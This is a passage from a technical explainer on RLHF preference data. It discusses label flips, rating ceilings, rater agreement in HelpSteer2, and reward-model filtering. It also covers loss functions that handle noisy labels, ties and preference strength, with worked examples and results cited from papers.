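A flip rate of 0.2 turns a preference of 0.90 for response A into 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is log(p / (1 − p)), so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At this flip rate, the observed preference can never exceed 0.80, which limits the learned difference to 1.39 however much better A is. When a developer uses the rewards to train a language model, halving every reward difference has the same effect as doubling the penalty strength β.

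As long as e is below 0.5, though, a preference above 0.5 stays above 0.5, and a reward model with enough data can still rank the responses correctly. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) saw this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* when they flipped labels at random in four datasets. With 30% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, their reward models kept 93–95% of their best accuracy, but the predicted preference probabilities moved towards 0.5. A test that counts only correct orderings can therefore miss a lot of label noise.

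Random tie-breaking gives tied pairs a flip rate of 0.5, so their observed preference is 0.5 whatever p is. In the example, comparing exact impressions favours A 76% of the time and gives a reward difference of 1.15. After rounding, the ceiling and random tie-breaking, the labels favour A only 59% of the time and the difference falls to 0.36. Flipping a third of the original labels at random would have the same effect. The 24% of exact comparisons that favour B are less of a problem, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for close pairs to go either way.

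### Why reliability falls as responses improve

Classical test theory, which is older than item response theory, treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error. Its formula for reliability resembles the one for marginal reliability:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the errors and 1.2 for the true scores, reliability is 0.85. If stronger models make the responses more alike and the standard deviation of their true scores falls to 0.5, reliability falls to 0.50. At 0.3, it is 0.26. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases. Classical test theory usually treats errors as equally large at every level of quality.

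A ceiling violates that assumption because it cuts off errors as well as true differences. In the example, A's recorded score averages 4.96 and B's 4.79, so the gap shrinks by 64%, from 0.5 to 0.18. The typical random error shrinks by only about a third, from 0.50 to 0.32. The scores therefore become less reliable, even though repeated ratings of the same response vary less.

### Agreement between HelpSteer2's raters

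Wang and colleagues measured agreement between HelpSteer2's human raters with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same response) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Squaring makes a four-point disagreement count 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa rose on every dimension during quality control:

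| Dimension | Initial ratings | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The team clarified rules, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account, and removed raters who often disagreed with others. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

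Some of the increase would have happened even if nobody had rated more carefully. When a response had five raters, the team kept only the three who agreed most. If five raters gave 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the team would keep 3, 4 and 4. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth must have had five.

Coherence appears to have a lower kappa than helpfulness mostly because its scores vary less between responses, so the low kappa doesn't show that people rated coherence more carelessly. If two raters have the same average and spread, kappa's denominator is twice the variance of a single rating, so a narrower spread lowers kappa even when the raters disagree by the same amount. If each published score is an average of three ratings, the standard deviations given earlier (0.65 for coherence and 1.27 for helpfulness) imply that two raters typically differed by roughly 0.8 to 0.9 points on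 both dimensions.

Skewed scores can therefore produce a low kappa even when raters usually agree. Suppose two raters each score 100 responses, using only 4s and 5s:

| Scores | Both give 5 | Both give 4 | Different scores | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Balanced | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 0.68 |

In the saturated case, each rater gives a 5 to 90% of the responses, so the raters would agree 82% of the time by chance. They actually agree 84% of the time, only two percentage points more.

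For preference data, the low kappa reflects label reliability better than the high raw agreement does. In the saturated case, when one rater gives a 4, the other also gives a 4 only 20% of the time (2 of 10), compared with 84% (42 of 50) in the balanced case. Two responses in the saturated case can get different scores only if one of them gets a 4, so the preference labels depend on ratings that a second rater would rarely confirm.

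### Filtering labels with a reward model

A developer can check existing labels with a reward model instead of collecting more ratings. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the Tülu 3 data. In four of the five, the reward model gave the chosen response a higher reward in only 70–80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch in UltraFeedback to near-ties, noting that GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses the same score, which made the choice between them arbitrary.

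Ties probably explain only some of the observed disagreement. Pang and colleagues counted 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with margins below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset (see the previous section). If all of these were ties with arbitrary labels, any outside judge would disagree with about half of them, or 6% of the dataset. That would account for a fifth to a third of the disagreement.

The reward model, FsfairX, played no part in the original scoring, but its training data included UltraFeedback. So it probably agreed with UltraFeedback's labels more often than a judge not trained on that data would.

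Djuhera and colleagues then removed the pairs that FsfairX ordered differently from the labels and trained two models with DPO. These are the average scores on 14 benchmarks:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs → filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B, all pairs → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 → 52.85 | 58.39 → 59.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 → 51.36 | 57.02 → 58.56 |
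| Tülu 3 | 53.96 → 54.94 | 59.56 → 60.48 |

For Llama, filtering UltraFeedback raised DPO's gain from 1.3 to 2.8 points. More than half of the improvement came from two benchmarks, HumanEval, which tests coding, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

A comparison on HelpSteer3-Preference suggests that the direction of the reward model's preference matters more than its size. Keeping every pair that FsfairX ranked the same way as the label raised the averages by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered them by 1.1 and 0.7. But when Djuhera and colleagues pooled all five datasets and filtered only for agreement with the label, both models did worse than with the unfiltered Tülu 3 data.

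### Whether filtering removes errors or minority judgements

Better benchmark results don't prove that the removed labels were wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a more direct test that used two existing reward models as filters, keeping the labels that each model agreed with and reversing the rest. Human judges agreed with 69% and 72% of the kept labels, and with 57% and 61% of the reversed ones.

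The reward models thus caught more errors than they introduced, but not by much. If the human judges always picked a winner, they sided with the original label in about 40% of the pairs that the filter reversed. If a filter this accurate removed a quarter of a dataset, the labels' agreement with people would rise from about 63% to 70%, which could explain better training results. But the filter would also discard correct labels amounting to 10% of the original dataset.

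"Correct" here means that the label matches the human judges, who may disagree with each other for good reasons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording or different values as well as from mistakes. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps disagreements that another developer might discard as errors. It trains a reward model for a cultural minority only on the pairs in which a general reward model disagrees with the minority's label, because the other pairs add little that is specific to the group.

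A few ratings per response can't show whether raters disagree because they have different standards or because one of them misread the text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) makes this point about a hate speech dataset with three raters per post. If 20% of people sincerely held a minority view and nobody made mistakes, three random raters would split 2–1 on 48% of posts. The share would also be 48% if everyone held the same view but each rater made a mistake 20% of the time.

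Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because raters with a sincere minority view would repeat it, while raters who had made a random mistake would repeat it only 20% of the time. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) instead uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy annotations while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. In tests on synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining ratings.

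A single GPT-4 judge gave all the scores in UltraFeedback, so a filter can't exclude a minority of raters. It can still remove pairs in which GPT-4 detected a quality that the reward model did not. HelpSteer2 poses a more direct risk to minority views because it kept the three raters who agreed most, which could exclude a careful rater with a different standard.

### Ratings without a settled preference

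Sometimes a rater has no settled preference, so the rating reflects neither a mistake nor a minority view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such ratings in *Position*, using PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from 75 countries. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a routine greeting, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as having no underlying preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The classification relies partly on the researchers' view of which material could support a real preference.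 Still, ratings with no underlying preference seem likely on a saturated dimension, since a person may have no opinion about which of two perfectly clear responses is more coherent.

Removing inconsistent raters can change what the labels mean, as can removing unpopular labels. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological differences explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter wouldn't mainly remove one demographic or ideological group.

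Part of this pattern could be a ceiling effect. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so they would pass the filter and raise the harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

### Training losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer can also keep all the pairs and change the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues' method, robust DPO, assumes a known flip rate e and combines the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

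robust loss = ((1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2e).

Suppose the model's implied reward is 1 higher for the truly better response. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is wrong. With a flip rate of 0.2, the robust loss is −0.02 for the right label and 1.65 for the wrong one. Since 80% of the labels are right, the average robust loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on clean labels.

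This correction works only on average, so it needs more data. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the required number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. Compared with labels that have no flips, that means about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

They tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the preference labels flipped. With the method, the model's reviews averaged a reward of 0.99, as high as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. But they had first removed pairs whose true rewards were nearly equal, so the test left out the close comparisons that a ceiling makes common.

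The method also assumes that flips are unrelated to how hard a pair is to judge. A ceiling breaks this assumption. Suppose 40% of a dataset's pairs are ties with random labels and the other 60% have no flips, which gives an average flip rate of 0.2. Robust DPO in effect solves the flip formula for the original preference:

p = (observed preference − e) / (1 − 2e).

For the ties, the observed preference of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so the correction recovers nothing. For clear pairs with an observed preference of 0.90, the correction gives 1.17, which is impossible for a probability. Training would keep widening the reward difference in these pairs indefinitely.

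Later work lets the flip rate vary. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates flips that become more likely as the reward gap shrinks. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is to the model, and the gap between their implied rewards. Their loss, FA-DPO, ignores a pair with an estimated flip rate of 0.5, which is the right treatment for a randomly broken tie. When the estimate is above 0.5, the loss can train the model towards the opposite label, which could overrule a valid minority preference.

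The experiments compared the losses on UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B, first with the original labels and then with simulated label flips that depended on features of the pair. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model's implied reward is higher for the chosen response. The win rate compares the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Loss | Accuracy, original labels | Win rate, original labels | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
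|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 67.0% | 51.9% | 64.4% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 65.6% | 47.7% | 57.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 66.9% | 70.8% | 69.8% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, which shows how much its assumption of a constant flip rate can hurt performance. FA-DPO did far better, but the simulation gave it an advantage because the flips followed a rule, which made them easier to predict than arbitrary ones. With the original labels, FA-DPO raised accuracy by about 5 points but did not improve the win rate.

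Xu and colleagues also excluded pairs with margins of 0.5 or less from the test set, and from the training set whenever they added flips, so the experiment provides little evidence about close pairs near a ceiling. A developer who still has the original scores doesn't need to estimate a flip rate for exact ties, because the equal scores identify the pairs whose labels are arbitrary.

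## Comparing responses directly and training on preference strength

When two responses have tied ratings, a developer can ask raters to compare them directly to find out which is better. Filters and robust losses can limit the damage from arbitrary labels, but they don't provide this information. Raters can also state a preference strength, such as "slightly better" or "much better", which a chosen-or-rejected label leaves out.

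### What direct comparison recovered

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues added direct comparisons to HelpSteer2. After scoring both responses to a prompt, each rater chose one of six answers, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Raters could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which those three answers spanned more than two points.

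Helpfulness scores on the five-point scale tied in 26.8% of all pairs. Direct comparison revealed a preference for one response in 45.5% of those ties, or about 12% of the dataset. In another 7.4% of the dataset, the scores differed but the comparisons averaged out to no preference, so the share of pairs without a winner fell only from 26.8% to 21.9%.

Chance probably explains part of the 45.5%. If three raters see no difference and each picks one of the two "slightly better" answers at random, all three agree 25% of the time, and the pair then counts as having a preference. If five raters do the same, at least three always agree, so averaging the three most similar answers always produces a preference. Most pairs had three to five raters. Rounding may also have created some of the ties, if the team rounded its average helpfulness scores in the same way. A response with scores of 4, 4 and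 4 would then tie with one that got 4, 4 and 3.

Agreement on the raw comparisons was moderate, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar answers and dropping the widely spread ones raised kappa to 0.843. The team then excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to 0, which raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. As with HelpSteer2's ratings, selection inflates the two higher figures, so the raw kappa better indicates how far a new rater would agree with the others. The last step also removed mostly close pairs, which a ceiling makes hardest to separate.

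Wang and colleagues had also tried deriving preferences from differences between helpfulness scores, but Bradley-Terry models trained on these preferences performed comparatively poorly. The researchers suspect that people who score responses separately have different expectations from people who compare them.

NVIDIA's later judges use both formats. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and then rates the comparison from 1 to 6. The comparison scale has no midpoint, so the judge has to favour one response even if both get a 5. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge to compare every pair of responses to a prompt. This takes much more compute as the number of responses grows, since four responses make 6 pairs and 16 make 120. Scoring each response separately takes less compute, but whole-number scores still tie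 often. In *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests automatic ways of ranking research ideas, the tie rates of LLM judges restricted to whole numbers often exceeded 40–60%.

### Forced choices and ties

A rater who leans slightly towards one response may call the pair a tie if that option exists. Forcing a choice records the lean, but it also produces random answers from raters who have no preference. Using several raters per pair helps to tell a lean from a guess. The next table assumes three independent raters who always pick one of the "slightly better" answers, and a developer who records a preference only if all three agree:

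| Chance that each rater picks A | All three agree | Agreed preference is for A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 76% | 45% | 97% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

The 76% comes from comparing exact impressions in the previous section's example. Three forced choices give a label in 45% of cases, and that label is almost always right. A single set of whole-number scores capped at 5 separates the same responses in only 23% of cases, and 12% of those labels are wrong. If A and B are truly equal, though, forced choice still produces an arbitrary label a quarter of the time.

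When forced to choose, raters can also fall back on habits, such as favouring the response they read last. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters judged the second response slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. But the second response also had the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% against 33.9%), so stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order for each rater would remove the ambiguity.

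Alternatively, a developer can allow ties and train on them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with many votes, and 21.1% where the two models were closely matched. Ties therefore help show how close two models are, and discarding them makes the models look further apart.

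The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, but averaging the losses for the two possible labels gives a loss for a tie. If d is the difference between the two rewards,

tie loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the difference d between the two rewards is 0, and rises to 1.55 when d is 3, so training on a tie brings the rewards closer together.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, tested this loss on 32,768 pairs with different shares of ties. They simulated the labels with a strong reward model and trained two small models on them. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench, followed by its average loss when compared with the strong model's preference probabilities:

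| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 1B: accuracy, loss | Gemma 2 2B: accuracy, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6%, 1.04 | 83.2%, 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7%, 0.33 | 84.9%, 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5%, 0.42 | 82.8%, 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5%, 0.53 | 82.4%, 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2%, 0.69 | 49.3%, 0.69 |

Replacing pairs that had a winner with ties hardly changed accuracy until every pair was a tie. The main benefit was a much lower loss, which suggests that ties kept the models from becoming overconfident. A developer who drops ties would also have fewer pairs to train on.

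Evidence from outside language modelling is mixed. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict what will happen in simulated environments, and including ties had a small and inconsistent effect there. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for video generation, reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often gives tied videos clearly different rewards. It uses an extension of the model that also predicts ties:

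P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + k · e^r(B)).

The formula for B over A swaps the rewards, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With k set to 5, as in *Reward Lightning*, two responses with equal rewards tie 67% of the time. This kept the reward differences of tied videos near zero. Liu and colleagues consider the extension unnecessary for reward models because it adds a number to tune and later training doesn't need the probability of a tie.

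Either method helps only if the tied responses are actually close in quality. In the museum example, responses A and C both scored 5 for coherence, although C was better by 1.3. Training on that tie would train the reward model to score them equally, whereas leaving the pair out would not.

### Adding preference strength to the loss

Let d now be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and let m be the stated strength: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Developers have used strength in three variants of the regular Bradley-Terry loss:

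- regular loss = −log σ(d)
- margin loss = −log σ(d − m)
- scaled loss = −m · log σ(d)
- soft-label loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

In the soft-label loss, p is a probability that the developer assigns to each strength, for example 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Suppose raters called the chosen response "better", so that m is 2 and p is 0.85, and its reward is currently 1 higher than the other's:

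| Loss | Calculation | Value | Fall in loss per unit rise in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −log σ(1) | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin | −log σ(1 − 2) | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Scaled | 2 × 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Soft-label | 0.85 × 0.31 + 0.15 × 1.31 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The last column shows how strongly each loss favours a larger reward difference. The margin loss has the strongest effect here because it requires a lead of 2, so it treats a lead of 1 as a deficit of 1. Scaling has the same effect as including the pair twice. The soft-label loss is lowest when d is 1.73, which corresponds to a preference probability of 85%, and training reduces any larger difference.

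Wang and colleagues compared the regular, margin and scaled losses on the same preference data. They trained each model either from scratch, meaning directly from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, or after first teaching it to predict helpfulness scores:

| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, after training on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

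The scaled loss led by 1.2 points when models were trained from scratch. This lead is larger than the benchmark's standard error of about half a point, but too small to be conclusive with one model per loss. On Chat-Hard, the scaled loss scored 83.5, the regular loss 80.3 and the margin loss 78.5. The scaled loss therefore also did better at comparing good and great responses, which a saturated scale makes difficult.

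Direct comparisons didn't beat ratings on this benchmark. The helpfulness-only model described earlier scored 93.0, slightly higher than the best model trained only on comparisons. Combining the two formats gave the best result, which suggests that each provides information the other lacks. When the team used the three losses in DPO, the differences were too small to matter. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 40.4% for regular DPO, 41.1% with a margin and 41.0% with scaling, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

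The evidence on soft labels comes from simulations. Liu and colleagues trained the same two small models on increasingly fine-grained labels. For the Llama model, RewardBench accuracy was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with a tie level added and 81.0% with five levels. The corresponding figures for Gemma were 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. Most of the gain came from adding the tie level.

The simulation by Liu and colleagues assumes that the labels are right on average, so that 80% of people prefer a response labelled 80%. Human raters may use "slightly better" quite differently. Liu and colleagues therefore propose defining it in the instructions as the response that 75% of people would prefer, although raters may find that hard to judge.

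### The margin term in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta popularised the margin loss with *Llama 2* (2023). Its raters chose between four strengths, the weakest being "negligibly better or unsure", and the developers tried a small and a large set of margins. The table gives the helpfulness reward model's accuracy at each strength:

| Margins, from strongest to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
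|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins mainly helped with clearly different responses, where the model was already most accurate. They also pushed the rewards towards two extremes, and the larger set of margins did this more. The developers warned that such extreme rewards could affect reinforcement learning. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) similarly found that using a margin alone on strong preferences brought only minor gains, because those differences were already large. Combining the margin with soft labels worked better.

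*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. Meta also filtered out pairs of similar responses and, for some prompts, had people edit the chosen response to improve it further. Editing creates a comparison between two strong responses, so no one has to notice an existing difference. Preference strength can still be useful, since HelpSteer2-Preference later found a gain from scaling the loss by preference strength on a much smaller dataset. However, Lambert notes that most developers still leave it out.

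### Learning the boundaries between strength levels

Each of these variants requires the developer to choose numbers, such as how much more reward "much better" should represent than "better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) estimates these numbers from the data with ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. The model works much like the graded response model, with the reward difference d in place of latent quality. Boundaries divide the possible differences into seven levels, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (no clear preference) to 3 (much better). The probability that a label falls below a boundary b is σ(b − d).

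Suppose the boundaries are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and d is 1:

| Label | Range of differences | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worse, at any strength | Below −0.5 | 18% |
| No clear preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 20% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 26% |
| Much better | Above 3 | 12% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual label. For "better", it is −log 0.26 = 1.35. This loss is lowest at a difference of 2.25, midway between the boundaries for "better", and rises beyond that because "much better" becomes more likely.

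Training adjusts the rewards and boundaries together. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that both can grow without limit once every training pair falls within its correct range, because scaling them up together keeps lowering the loss. They prevent this with a penalty on large boundaries. Their most successful version also makes the boundaries symmetric, so a given preference strength means the same thing whichever response it favours.

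They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which gives six combinations of model and dataset. The averages over all six are:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft-label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Ordinal regression had the best average on both benchmarks, but it beat the strongest of the other three losses in only 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. Its largest lead was 4.1 points, with Llama on HelpSteer2, and its largest deficit was 3.9 points, with Zephyr on the same data. On Chat-Hard, it ranked first among all methods tested in four of the six combinations and last in one.

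Afsharrad and colleagues also examined the mistakes of two Llama models on RewardBench. The model trained with ordinal regression made 282 errors, and the one trained with the regular Bradley-Terry loss made 433. When they ranked a pair wrongly, the first model scored the worse response higher by 0.50 on average, and the second by 3.83. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 3.83 amounts to 98% confidence in the wrong answer, which could seriously mislead reinforcement learning. The smaller difference under ordinal regression may come partly from the penalty on boundaries, which keeps all reward differences small. Dividing each model's average difference on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical reward difference would show how much.

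To test resistance to label noise, they corrupted the training labels in two ways. One moved a label up or down by one level at random. The other replaced it with any of the seven levels at random. RewardBench scores changed as follows:

| Labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
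| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label by one level did no lasting harm, but a move that small can't reverse a preference. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. Upward and downward moves were also equally likely, so they mostly cancelled out. Accuracy fell steadily as more labels were replaced at random, which can reverse a preference.

The one-level column also suggests how much these results vary by chance. The score was 3.8 points higher with all labels moved than with 75% moved, although more noise should not help. All the models used the same random seed, so several of the differences in the main comparison could be due to chance.

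Predicting the exact strength remained difficult. On validation data from HelpSteer3, the ordinal model gave the exact level for about 55% of pairs and was within one level for about 85%. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, these figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Because the validation and test pairs come from different datasets, the drop doesn't measure how much the model overfitted. About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have no overall preference, so always answering "no clear preference" would be exactly right about 22% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the model.

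Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted boundaries to models already trained with the older losses. The best of these predicted the exact level for only 16.1% of HelpSteer2 test pairs, which they take as evidence for learning rewards and boundaries together. But they fitted the boundaries on the models' own training pairs, where reward differences are probably larger than on new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs would be a fairer test.

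### Measuring strength without a rating scale

Asking for strength on a scale can recreate the problem of coarse ratings. In MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgements per comparison, raters could call a preference only slight or clear. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, looked for other signs of strength and used only their order. Their method sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking. The probability that a given comparison comes next is

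e^d / (1 + the sum of e^d over all comparisons not yet ranked).

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with no difference, which always comes last. Placing it last favours positive values of d, where the chosen response has the higher reward. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes σ(d) and the loss is the regular Bradley-Terry loss.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref using three signs of preference strength and averaged the results over 30 runs. Training on agreement between raters raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the regular loss, and matched the regular loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Training on the strengths raters stated added only 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.41). They also tried response time, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. It did poorly, but raters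 also had to answer other questions about each pair, which may have obscured how long the choice took.

Agreement therefore looks more useful than stated strength, but it requires several raters per pair. It also measures how reliably people notice a difference, not how much the difference matters. All four raters might prefer a response without a spelling mistake, even if the mistake hardly affects its quality. *ResponseRank* also discards ties, although they could be evidence of very weak preferences.

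*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* instead has a judge look at two preference pairs and decide which contains the stronger preference. The reward difference in the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(d(stronger pair) − d(weaker pair)).

Training holds the weaker pair's difference fixed, since otherwise the loss could fall by reversing that preference. The method thus gets a continuous margin from a simple choice. GPT-4.1 made these choices for a sample of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and tied on 7.9% of its comparisons. The experimenters used the results to train Llama 3.2 3B and compared it with models whose margins or scaling came from UltraFeedback's scores:

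| Training | Win rate against regular DPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Regular DPO | | 7.7% |
| Margins from scores | 56.9% | 10.4% |
| Scaling by scores | 50.7% | 8.1% |
| Margins from compared preferences | 62.2% | 11.1% |

The win rates in the middle column come from a reward model trained on UltraFeedback. The lead on AlpacaEval 2 is within the margin of error, so the advantage over ordinary score margins is less certain than it looks in the middle column. The method also ranked UltraFeedback test pairs only slightly more accurately than regular DPO (63.0% versus 62.8%).

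Another version, which gave every original pair the same number of weaker pairs for comparison, raised accuracy on the full dataset from 71% to 80%. But accuracy rose slightly further when uninformative labels replaced the strength labels. The gain may therefore have come from how often the training data included weak preferences rather than from information about strength.

### Differences that raters never recorded

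Ordinal regression can correct a scale with uneven steps. If raters reserve "much better" for extreme cases, its boundary moves outwards, and the label then implies a larger reward difference. But this doesn't help with two responses that raters recorded as equal. With symmetric boundaries at −b and b, the probability of a tie is

σ(b − d) − σ(−b − d),

which is the same for d and −d. If b is 2, for example, a tie has a probability of 63% whether the first response is better by 1.3 or worse by 1.3. When many ties hide large differences, the learned boundaries can move further apart, so that training no longer forces the rewards so close together. The ties still contain no evidence about which response is better, which the reward model can only infer from other pairs.

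If a developer calculates preference strength by subtracting saturated scores, neither a margin nor scaling can show which response is better when the scores are tied. Strength losses are more useful with newly collected comparisons, though these can also become uninformative as responses improve. Over the 14 batches of preference data collected for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that raters called negligibly different rose sharply as the models improved. The reward models were right on only 54–55% of these pairs, with or without a margin.

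An overall preference may also fail to show which response is better on a saturated dimension such as coherence, because people can prefer the less coherent response for its accuracy. MultiPref avoids this by collecting separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and a developer could do the same for coherence.

Before paying for a full set of comparisons, the developer can check whether people see differences between responses that tied at the top score. Three people independently choose the more coherent response in each of a sample of these pairs, with the responses shown in random order. If they are only guessing, all three will agree in about 25% of pairs. A clearly higher share means they are responding to some difference the scores missed, though it could be length or style instead of coherence. Asking them for reasons, or comparing responses of similar length,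 would help show which it is.
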